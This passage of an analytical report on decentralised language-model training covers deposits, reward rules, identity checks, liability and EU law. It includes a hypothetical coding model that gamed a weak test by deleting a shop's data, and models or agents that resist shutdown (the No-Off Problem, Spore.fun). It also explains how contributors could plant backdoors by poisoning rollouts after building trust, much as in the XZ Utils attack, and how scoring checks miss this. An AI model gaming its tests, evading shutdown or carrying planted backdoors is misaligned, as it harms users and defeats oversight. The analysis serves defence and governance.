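The condition works fairly well against someone who runs a smaller model to save money, because the coordinator knows roughly what a rollout costs to generate and can set the deposit accordingly. But the coordinator doesn't know what a backdoor is worth to someone who wants to plant one, so the condition works badly against them. A deposit of $1,000 with 5% of files checked deters cheating for gains up to about $53. If a criminal group would pay $100,000 for a backdoor in a popular coding model, the deposit would have to exceed $1.9 million, which few honest volunteers could afford.

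*Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) proves that validators do best by reporting honestly if their deposits are large enough, but the proof assumes a known upper limit on what they could gain outside the network. A government or ideological opponent that wants to sabotage a model may have no such limit.

A larger deposit also doesn't help if q is close to zero. A contributor who correctly runs the required program on poisoned data passes every check on the computation, and Nautiyal's results suggest that tracing the harm afterwards is unreliable. The contributor may also have withdrawn the deposit by the time anyone finds the backdoor. A network could hold deposits for several months after releasing a model, which would at least leave something to confiscate, but this would also tie up honest contributors' money.

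### One person with many keys

All these penalties weaken if a contributor can replace a banned key with a new one. One person with many keys can also outvote honest participants, or pose as both of the workers who are supposed to check each other. A deposit for each key makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Grail's payment rule discourages miners from splitting their work among several keys. Each miner's weight is proportional to the fourth power of their share of the valid rollouts:

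weight = share⁴

A miner with half of all rollouts has a reward weight of (½)⁴, or 1/16. If the miner splits the work equally between two keys, each key has a weight of (¼)⁴, or 1/256, and together they have 1/128, an eighth of the original weight.

The loss of income may be smaller, because it also depends on the other miners. Suppose the network divides a fixed sum in proportion to the weights. If the miner produces half of the rollouts and a single rival produces the rest, splitting the miner's work across two keys reduces its pay from 50% of the total to 11%. But if 50 small miners produce the rest, its pay falls only from 99.999% to 99.994%, so a dominant miner could use two keys and lose almost no income.

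That example also shows how strongly the rule concentrates rewards. Grail's most productive miner delivers about 55 times as many rollouts as a single A100 with the standard software, so it gets roughly nine million times the weight. A newcomer with one processor earns almost nothing. The weights also determine which miners the trainer trusts, so the model may learn mostly from a few participants. The coordinator then has fewer contributors to watch, but each can do more damage.

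The rule deters only people who care about the payments. Someone who wants to poison the model, or keep a spare key in case of a ban, may accept lower payments.

### How Gauntlet scores updates

Covenant-72B used a different system, Gauntlet, to decide whose updates to include and whom to pay. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier version, which they used to pretrain a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator applies a scaled-down copy of a participant's update to the model and measures the change in loss, the model's prediction error:

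LossScore = loss before the update − loss after it

A useful update has a positive score. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator compares a few randomly chosen participants and updates a rating for each, as in chess. In simulations, a participant who trained on twice as much data soon had a higher rating, and one whose model was three steps out of date fell behind in the ratings.

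Participants can see one another's updates, so one could copy another's update or submit the same work under several keys. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns different data to each key. An update should lower the loss more on its assigned data than on other data. For example, a participant passes if their update lowers the loss by 0.003 on the assigned data and 0.002 on random data. A copied update usually shows no such difference. The validator keeps a running average of each participant's passes and failures and multiplies the participant's rating by this average.

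Faster checks catch late files, wrong formats and outdated models. Each failure reduces the participant's running average by a quarter, so five in a row leave only 24% of it. The network then uses only the updates of the highest-scoring participants. In the smaller run, it used the top 15. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them.

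Gauntlet also squares the scores before calculating payments, so that someone with ten processors has a reason to submit one good update instead of ten weak ones. This is a milder form of grail's rule. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 processors, which probably did more than the payment rule to limit false identities.

Gauntlet rewards useful training work but doesn't test for backdoors. An update can lower the loss on ordinary text and still teach the model to misbehave after a trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious participants may escape detection and that one bad update can get through before the participant's score falls. They limit the harm from a single bad update by scaling all updates to the same size. Gauntlet would also need a different score for reinforcement learning, where a lower loss on fixed text doesn't necessarily mean better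 answers.

In the version used for the smaller model, the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of accepted participants. An attacker who could afford the largest deposit could therefore control that list without having to fool the scoring system.

### Checking identities

At least 70 keys contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because keys on Bittensor can change owners. But one person may have held several keys, so the true number could be lower. Transferable keys are also a problem for reputation, since an attacker can buy one with a good record.

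Coordinators can ask for more than a key. Some earlier networks, including the one that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, accepted only participants whom the organisers had approved. A network could instead require a passport check, or a credential that proves someone is a unique person without revealing their name. Either would make it harder for someone to return after a ban or to pose as many contributors. A verified name would also give courts someone to pursue, though it would not settle who is liable.

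Identity checks carry a greater privacy risk here than for an ordinary online account. A blockchain permanently records each key's contributions and payments, so a leaked list matching names to keys would reveal each person's full history. This could be dangerous for contributors in countries whose governments disapprove of the project. The checks would also exclude honest people who have no suitable documents, and a well-funded attacker can pay someone else to pass them.

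Participants are often less anonymous than they appear. INTELLECT-2's orchestrator had access to its workers' IP addresses, and participants in Covenant-72B had to use cloud storage, whose provider probably had their billing details. An investigator with a court order might identify some participants from these records, but a careful attacker could use rented machines and a false name.

A sensible compromise would be to vary identity checks by type of contribution. Someone who generates rollouts from assigned questions could stay anonymous, because validators can check most of that work. People who write tasks, graders or demonstrations have much more influence and are harder to check, so the coordinator has a better reason to ask who they are. An independent organisation could keep the names off the network's own servers and disclose them only under published conditions.

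### The XZ Utils case

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, shows what a patient contributor can do without revealing their real name. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to the tools' volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish new versions.

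In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data, and put part of the code that activated it only in the release packages, not in the public source code that other developers were likely to read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer. Most Linux distributions had not yet included the affected versions in their stable releases.

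Investigators had more than two years of Jia Tan's public changes and messages. They quickly identified the account that had planted the code, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it. The project removed the account, though whoever controlled it had presumably expected to lose it.

Grail gives its trainer rollouts only from miners with a good record, which works against people who cheat regularly to save money. But Jia Tan had a good record until the attack, and a miner could similarly behave well for months and then send poisoned rollouts during one window. The trainer would use those rollouts before the validators had finished checking them. The attacker would lose a trusted key and some future income, which would matter little to someone who had joined only to plant the backdoor.

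Networks can reduce this danger by checking trusted contributors as often as new ones and by limiting how much any one contributor can supply. They can also require a second person, whose identity they have verified, to approve contributed graders and tasks. A backdoor in a model's weights doesn't slow the model down, so networks can't count on someone happening to notice a slowdown, as happened with Jia Tan's backdoor.

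## Who is responsible, and who can stop or withdraw a model

Banning the key used to plant a backdoor doesn't remove the backdoor from the model. Other people designed the checks that missed it, released the model and built it into products, so someone still has to work out who should be held responsible for the harm and who can stop it.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for its results. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) recounts Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that computers erode accountability further, because complicated systems have many makers, their workings are hidden, and everyone can blame a "bug". In 2022, Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper and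 colleagues extended the argument to machine learning.

Suppose a network trains a coding model that later deletes a shop's customer records. One contributor wrote a practice task whose test checked only that an error message was gone. Others ran the model honestly, and in some rollouts it removed the error by deleting the data that caused it. Validators confirmed that the right model had produced those answers, and the trainer rewarded the answers. The coordinator tested the model's coding ability and released it, and the shop let it change the database without approval. Nobody intended the harm, and each party can truthfully say that it also depended on someone else's mistake.

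What contributors knew, or should have known, and what they could have changed matter more to their responsibility than the size of their contribution. Dividing blame by share of the work would leave hardly any for each person. One rollout in a step of INTELLECT-2, for example, was one of 4,096, or about 0.02%. But moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided this way. Suppose 100 people each knowingly pour a spoonful of poison into a reservoir, and the spoonfuls are harmless alone but together make the water deadly. None of them can excuse themselves by saying they added only 1% of the poison, though someone who thought the spoon held sugar is hardly to blame.

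### The coordinator

The coordinator is usually the strongest candidate on both counts. Prime Intellect set INTELLECT-2's recipe, while each outside worker saw only a small part of the run. In the shop example, the coordinator accepted the faulty task and could have read the rollouts or tested the model for destructive shortcuts.

If a contributor secretly plants a backdoor, the coordinator has a partial excuse because it didn't know. But it knew it was admitting strangers, and it decided how much of their work to check. If it checked 5% of files and released the model without a safety test, it exposed users to a risk they had no say in. A coordinator that had screened the data, replayed much of the training and tested the result would be less to blame for the same backdoor.

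People may also blame the coordinator simply because it is the only party they can identify. Hu and Rong discuss Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. This could happen to a company that only writes swarm software. Gensyn should be held responsible for a flaw in its code, but hardly for a grader that a stranger adds to a swarm Gensyn doesn't run.

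### Whoever releases or deploys the model

The case for blaming whoever releases or deploys a model is that they choose to expose other people to it. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website system Drupal, divides responsibility by who controls each decision. It holds developers responsible for testing and release, sites that host models for showing where a file came from and that nobody has altered it, product builders for what the model is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers have separate duties.

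By this standard, the shop bears much of the blame. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would have prevented the loss, whatever had gone wrong in training. But a shop can't be expected to find a hidden backdoor when even specialised auditing agents usually missed the planted behaviour in the hardest *AuditBench* models. The shop is therefore more responsible for how much damage the model could do than for the fault itself.

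The essay, whose author openly supports open-weight models, considers a model with one developer. In a training network, the "developer" may be hundreds of people, so someone has to apply the same principle again among them.

### The contributors

A person who plants a backdoor is fully to blame for it, even if they supplied only 250 documents out of millions. Someone who correctly generates rollouts from assigned questions is least to blame, because they know little about the result and can change almost nothing. People who write tasks and graders fall in between. They control what the model learns to do, and a careful writer would ask how a model might cheat.

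Contributors can also know what a run is for. Someone who lends a machine to a project that openly aims to make a model refuse fewer requests can't claim to be surprised when the model answers a dangerous one, though they may reasonably have expected the coordinator to set limits.

Contributors may also own part of the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes giving them ownership in proportion to the computing they supply, and a say in governing the model. People who profit from every use of a model and help decide its future are more like business partners than suppliers. They would remain responsible after training ended, because they could still press for changes or stop running the model.

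### The network as a whole, or nobody

A company can bear responsibility as a body because it has a way of making decisions, can change its conduct and has assets to lose. Some blockchain networks have weaker forms of these features through votes and a treasury. But Hu and Rong point out that voting by token favours the rich, attracts few voters and excludes people who hold no tokens. A fine paid from the treasury would also fall on honest members, while the person who did the damage might already have left. Until a network can decide and act as one body, blaming it as a whole mostly lets the people who made the decisions escape blame.

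The remaining answer is that nobody is responsible. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies shouldn't use fully autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for war crimes the weapons committed. The same reasoning would count against building a training network whose members nobody can identify or restrain.

However, designers who build such a network knowing that they will lose control of it are responsible for taking that risk, even if they can't foresee the particular harm. So the argument is a good reason not to build some systems, but it doesn't show that nobody is to blame once they exist. It also doesn't yet apply to INTELLECT-2, grail, Hermes 4.3 or RL Swarm, since a named company wrote the software for each.

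### The No-Off Problem

Assigning blame for a harmful model does not stop it. Long, who works at Agora's developer, Pluralis Research, says that no single party can halt a collectively trained model. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the core risk of training models this way. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but a model spread over many independent machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online.

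Suppose 1,000 machines run a model and any 50 are enough to keep it going. At least 951 have to leave to stop it. If 90% of the owners agree that the model is dangerous and switch off their machines, 100 remain, twice as many as required. Owners who stay also earn money from the model, which may attract new ones. Long adds that a model good at influencing people could recruit more machines, even without self-awareness.

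Long suggests sabotaging the training as an emergency measure. If the network relies on deposits and occasional checks, outsiders could join repeatedly and send bad updates. With a deposit of $1,000 and 5% of updates checked, each bad update would cost an average of $50 in lost deposits, so 10,000 of them would cost about $500,000. A government could easily afford that, though it would ruin an ordinary cheat. If checking became cheap and nearly perfect, sabotage would no longer work, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option.

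Better verification protects a training run from saboteurs, but it also protects a dangerous run from people trying to stop it. Leaving the checks weak would be a poor solution, since anyone could use the same weakness against a harmless model, and it would not help with a model that had finished training. If a network's participants want an off switch, they have to build one and decide who may use it.

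### The case that decentralised training still reduces risk

Despite this, Long argues that decentralised training makes advanced AI safer overall. A few companies would otherwise shape what millions of people learn, for instance through AI tutors that explain politics and economics. Smaller countries could contribute to a shared model and influence its design instead of accepting one built elsewhere. Rival developers would have less reason to race each other if cooperation gave them a better model than any could train alone.

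The argument about racing depends on decentralised networks becoming larger than the biggest companies. According to Long, Bitcoin mining averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100 processors draw. But Bitcoin machines can't train language models, and decentralised runs are still far smaller than the largest company runs. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralised training, and expect them to stay ahead.

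Long's further claim that a public recipe and dataset would remove the danger of secretly poisoned models is too strong, because harmless-looking data can carry hidden traits and an open network gives many more people the chance to poison a model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and misuse it. Long would prevent this by splitting the model across many machines so that nobody could assemble a full copy for less than the cost of training a new one. Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2 lack this protection because their developers published the weights. Splitting the model would also prevent independent auditors from examining the weights, and the No-Off Problem would apply in full because the model could run only on the network.

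Kryś and colleagues don't take a side on whether decentralisation is good overall. They see benefits, including less concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner. They expect decentralisation to spread advanced abilities more widely, particularly if companies stop publishing strong open-weight models. They also think post-training suits decentralised networks especially well because it can work with little communication. In their view, governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

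Kryś and colleagues object that a true peer-to-peer network could make a model harder to shut down by removing a point of control that governments have now. Even when a model's weights are public, running it at scale still takes specialised hardware, usually in large data centres whose owners can refuse a customer. Authorities might not even notice the training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues say that a developer could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern.

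### What a coordinator can still withdraw

For most existing networks, withdrawing a model is harder than stopping its training. Prime Intellect could have halted INTELLECT-2 by turning off its own cluster, and Templar could have halted grail by stopping its trainer. Neither can recall copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

A coordinator that finds a backdoor after release can take down the official copy, ask hosting sites to do the same, publish a warning and release a corrected version. Drupal's security team similarly keeps a flaw private while someone prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. A model's coordinator could prepare by keeping a public list of known faults and a contact address for reports. Publishing a backdoor's trigger would help users block it but also let attackers use it on every copy still running, so the coordinator should think carefully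 before doing so.

These measures only reach people who are paying attention, so the decision to release matters most. The founder of Drupal would let governments block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier to cause and blocking it would really reduce the danger. By July 2026 the founder had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected one eventually would. A coordinator can hold itself to a stricter standard, and delaying a release for a few weeks of testing is a much smaller burden than trying to withdraw a model afterwards.

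### Rules that don't need a responsible person

Hu and Rong ask how to govern a system when there is nobody to give orders to. They distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where an identified person can't change the system. They illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who sent money to whom. It kept running after a court imprisoned one of its founders. But sanctions sharply reduced its use, because they were followed by the businesses people relied on to reach it. Pressure on the people around a system can therefore reduce harm even if nobody can switch the system off.

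Hu and Rong's most extreme AI example is Spore.fun, whose agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, seize their money or shut them down.

Ordinary rules address someone who can understand and obey them. Hu and Rong propose putting some rules into the protocol instead, so that a forbidden action simply fails. They give two draft standards for Ethereum as examples:

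- ERC-8004 creates registries of agents' identities, reputations and validated work. An agent that isn't registered can't be found by others or build a reputation.
- ERC-8183 holds the payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work.

A training network could use the same approach by refusing to pay for an unverified update, or by withholding a model's release until several named auditors had signed a report. But a protocol can enforce only what a program can check, such as whether the auditors signed, and not whether they looked hard enough for a backdoor. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents can also avoid such rules by moving to another network.

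The proposal moves responsibility to the people who write and maintain the protocol, whom authorities can often still find. Hu and Rong argue that these people's power needs a legitimate basis, that others must be able to understand and contest the rules, and that no group should be able to use the rules to dominate everyone else. They warn that protocol designers could otherwise become powerful without answering to anyone.

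Their account probably overstates how far this problem already applies to training. They place Prime Intellect at the fully decentralised end of their scale, but the company made nearly all the important choices in INTELLECT-2. Anyone assessing a network therefore has to find out who can actually change it, and insiders may disagree about who that is.

### Covenant AI and Bittensor

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, separate projects that pay their participants in newly created tokens. Covenant AI ran three of them until 9 April 2026, when its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports, Dare wrote that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie", and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control. Steeves answered the specific accusations the next day, according to The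 Block:

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so; he sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected payments as any sale would |
| He took away the team's ability to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting what he called honest criticism, then restored the ability |
| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He wasn't sure what this meant |
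| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts of the payments may partly describe the same events. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* explains that a subnet's payments depend on how many tokens investors move in and out of it. A large holder can therefore lower a subnet's income by selling, without any special authority. But the formula averages these flows over about 87 days, so a single sale should reduce payments gradually, which doesn't sound much like a suspension. On 10 April, BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant's accusations.

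Steeves did not answer the broader claim that he controls the Triumvirate, the group that approves changes to the network. Bittensor's *Governance* describes the Triumvirate as three keys belonging to one organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, and confirms that token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Anyone can join the network and train a model, but only the holders of these three keys can authorise an upgrade. Control of the rules is therefore highly centralised, whether or not Steeves directs the other signers.

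Some evidence suggests that Steeves did, but it comes from interested or anonymous sources. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes a website called Tao Papers, launched on the day of Dare's announcement with material from unnamed whistleblowers. According to the site, 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and the other signers approved them within minutes without public discussion. If that is true, the three keys offered little protection against one person's decisions, although the signers may have discussed the changes privately beforehand.

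When Steeves stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, he admitted that the blockchain wasn't fully decentralised, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. The foundation still paid for infrastructure and ran important machines.

Covenant also had enough control to abandon three supposedly open projects without asking the miners who worked on them or the people who had invested in them. Gaspar reports that it sold all its subnet tokens, and that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost instantly. Gaspar, who has a financial interest in Bittensor, thinks Steeves dispelled many of the accusations, and repeats Steeves's allegation that Dare was trying to raise money for a new venture.

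Some of the training work continued after Covenant left Bittensor. Covenant said it would carry on outside the network. Because its code was public, other people soon took over Templar's old subnet and began training a 1-billion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model there. It is less clear what happened to grail. If someone found a backdoor in Covenant-72B today, Covenant would be the obvious party to investigate it and warn users, but its departure from the network would not have removed copies that people had already downloaded.

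### Bittensor's planned reform

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would add a second vote after the Triumvirate's. Once two of the Triumvirate's three members had approved a proposal, up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners would have between one and two days to vote on it. If all 32 seats were filled, cancelling the proposal would take 17 votes. Otherwise it would take effect automatically.

This would be a real but limited check on the Triumvirate. Miners wouldn't get seats for their work, only people on an approved list could make proposals, and one person with several keys might hold several seats. Bittensor had not introduced the system by August 2026. Steeves promised decentralised governance by the end of 2026, but his June roadmap aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*.

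The reform would address Covenant's complaint, but it would also make the network harder to stop. TAO Daily describes the goal as a blockchain that is harder to control or shut down, and its article *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that the Opentensor Foundation plans to dissolve eventually, which would leave no central organisation to contact. The voters could still act quickly in an emergency, because a proposal with 24 of the 32 votes would take effect immediately. They could cut off payments to a subnet that was training a dangerous model, but its miners could carry on if someone else paid them.

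## Who is liable in law

No court is known to have decided who is liable for a model that many outsiders trained together. Lawyers have to apply rules written mostly for companies, so many of their answers about networks of contributors are inferences.

The law creates two separate kinds of responsibility. Regulatory duties, such as those in the EU AI Act, require a party to keep documents or run tests, and an authority can fine it if it does not. Civil liability makes a party pay for someone else's loss. A coordinator can comply with every regulation and still have to compensate a person its model has injured.

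### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A provider can be based outside the EU and can give the model away. But placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a release by unpaid volunteers may not count.

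The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to joint projects. If several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, and the consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

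On this reading, the provider of Covenant-72B is most naturally Covenant AI, not the people who supplied the machines. A contributor resembles the contractor in another of the Commission's examples, who develops a model for a company that then releases it. In that example, the company is the provider. A company is also the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's hosting site. The consortium rule doesn't fit RL Swarm well, because its participants have no shared model.

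The model must also be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³, is above this threshold, while Pluralis-8B, at about 2.6 × 10²², is below it.

A provider has to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. The Act requires model evaluations, incident reports and strong cybersecurity only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that, so its coordinator could meet all its duties as a provider without checking the model for backdoors.

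### The one-third rule applied to INTELLECT-2

Post-training networks usually start with someone else's model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after a model is modified. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

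INTELLECT-2 shows how high that limit is. Its starting point, QwQ-32B, has about 32 billion parameters and is based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba says it trained on 18 trillion tokens. The guidelines accept the usual estimate of six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of this is about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many tokens they used in reinforcement learning, but their other figures allow a deliberately high estimate. They ran their experiments over two weeks, and each step took at least 20 minutes, so there were at most about 1,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 answers of up to about 32,800 tokens. If every answer had been that long, training would have used 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens and about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The longest answers the company asked for in its main run were 10,000 tokens, so the real figure is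 probably much lower.

| Estimate | FLOP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-third limit | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Training, every answer at maximum length | 2.6 × 10²² | 2% |
| Training, answers averaging 10,000 tokens | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.7% |
| Training at maximum length, plus the outsiders' rollouts | 1.4 × 10²³ | 12% |

Prime Intellect was therefore far below the limit on any of these estimates. With answers averaging 10,000 tokens, it would have needed about 150,000 steps to reach the limit, which would take more than five years at 20 minutes per step. Alibaba's own reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B would raise the limit further.

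The last row matters because outsiders used about 4.5 times as much compute to generate rollouts as the company used to train on them. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which seems to exclude rollouts. But when it assesses whether a model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP, it generally counts compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discarded. The outsiders' rollouts could therefore help push a model into the systemic-risk category, but they wouldn't help make the coordinator a provider.

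A different limit applies if the modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took. For an ordinary model, the limit is then a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is 35 times lower than the limit for INTELLECT-2. The high estimate for training alone would still be below this limit, but training and rollouts together would be about four times the limit. A network's legal position can thus depend on whether another company has published its token count.

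The one-third rule covers only modifiers who act independently of the original provider. If Alibaba had hired Prime Intellect's network to post-train QwQ-32B, the result would have remained Alibaba's model, and Alibaba would have been responsible for it no matter how many outside contributors took part.

### Large changes from little computing

Compute is a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one six-millionth of the limit for INTELLECT-2. That much fine-tuning could well be enough to plant a backdoor, judging by Souly and colleagues' experiments.

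The original provider has no duty to document changes that someone else makes, and a modifier below the limit normally has none either. A coordinator could therefore remove a model's refusals without anyone having to report the change under the rules for model providers.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, criticise the rule on these grounds, noting that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. They would keep the one-third limit but add a short assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if either test showed a substantial change. In their examples, well-curated industrial data would usually raise no concern, while data from a source known for hate speech would. By the same logic, unscreened demonstrations from anonymous contributors should probably count as a warning sign.

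Hacker and Holweg's approach fits training networks better because it considers what contributors could teach the model. Its drawback is that two people assessing the same data may disagree, whereas a developer can usually estimate compute in advance. Hacker and Holweg accept that thorough testing after every modification would be a heavy burden for small developers, so they propose only a short assessment.

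They also argue that anyone who puts their own name on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, as is already the case for high-risk AI systems. Prime Intellect might qualify on that ground, because it released INTELLECT-2 under a name that suggests a link with the company. The Commission's guidelines don't mention rebranding as a separate way to become a provider.

The European Commission could still decide that a small modification was significant, because the one-third limit is only an indicator, but it doesn't seem inclined to. In its published answers to common questions, it writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they cross the limit. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and the new training data. For a network, this documentation would at least provide an official description of the material that contributors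 supplied.

### Open models and payments in tokens

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the model must not have systemic risk.

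The provider also can't monetise the model. The European Commission counts charging for a licence as monetisation, even if only commercial users pay, and also showing paid advertisements on a website that is the only way to access the model. Requiring users' personal data generally counts too. The provider can sell optional services if the model remains freely available without them, so Prime Intellect's sale of computing power shouldn't by itself disqualify its models.

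The guidelines don't mention crypto tokens. The answer probably depends on who pays whom:

- Grail pays miners for generating rollouts. That is a cost of making the model and not a price for using it, so it probably isn't monetisation.
- If users had to spend tokens to run a model that existed only on the network, this would almost certainly be monetisation. Such a model would also fail the requirement to publish the weights. Long's plan to split a model among many machines would have both problems.
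- A coordinator may hold tokens that become more valuable when it releases a free model. Here the answer is unclear, because the Commission includes "other types of monetisation strategies" but mostly gives examples in which users pay or watch advertisements.

These are inferences from the guidelines, and a court could disagree. If a network lost the exemption, its coordinator would have to keep technical documentation, which might need to include details of contributed data that nobody recorded during training.

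### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to recall a model.

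The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says 24 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks.

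Open-source providers must produce that summary too, so a regulator may ask a training network for it first. A coordinator that kept only hashes of its contributors' data would struggle to write it. The coordinator would probably have time to discuss the problem with the AI Office. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office prefers technical talks and expects to use its formal powers when talks prove insufficient.

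Older models have a longer deadline. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025, so if the company is a provider at all, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Covenant-72B appeared in 2026, so the longer deadline does not apply to it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, apparently doesn't change the duties of model providers or the one-third rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, and none of them affects either. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. A coordinator that released a model and also ran a chatbot on it would therefore deal with the AI Office about both.

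One of the amendments does concern behaviour. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned placing AI systems on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them from generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has no compute threshold, so a network that offered an image generator in the EU would need such safeguards however little training it had done.

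### The Product Liability Directive

The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability for damage. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves national law and the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. INTELLECT-2, Hermes 4.3 and Covenant-72B were all released before then, so they remain under the previous directive, from 1985. Lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

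The new directive settles the dispute by defining software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. It treats the developer as the manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't mention a model's weights, but they are probably software or a component of it.

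Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If a model deleted a shop's customer records, the shop would therefore have to rely on its contracts or national negligence law, but someone who lost their family photographs to the same model could claim.

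**Modified products.** Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available becomes a manufacturer too. Product-safety law determines which changes are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

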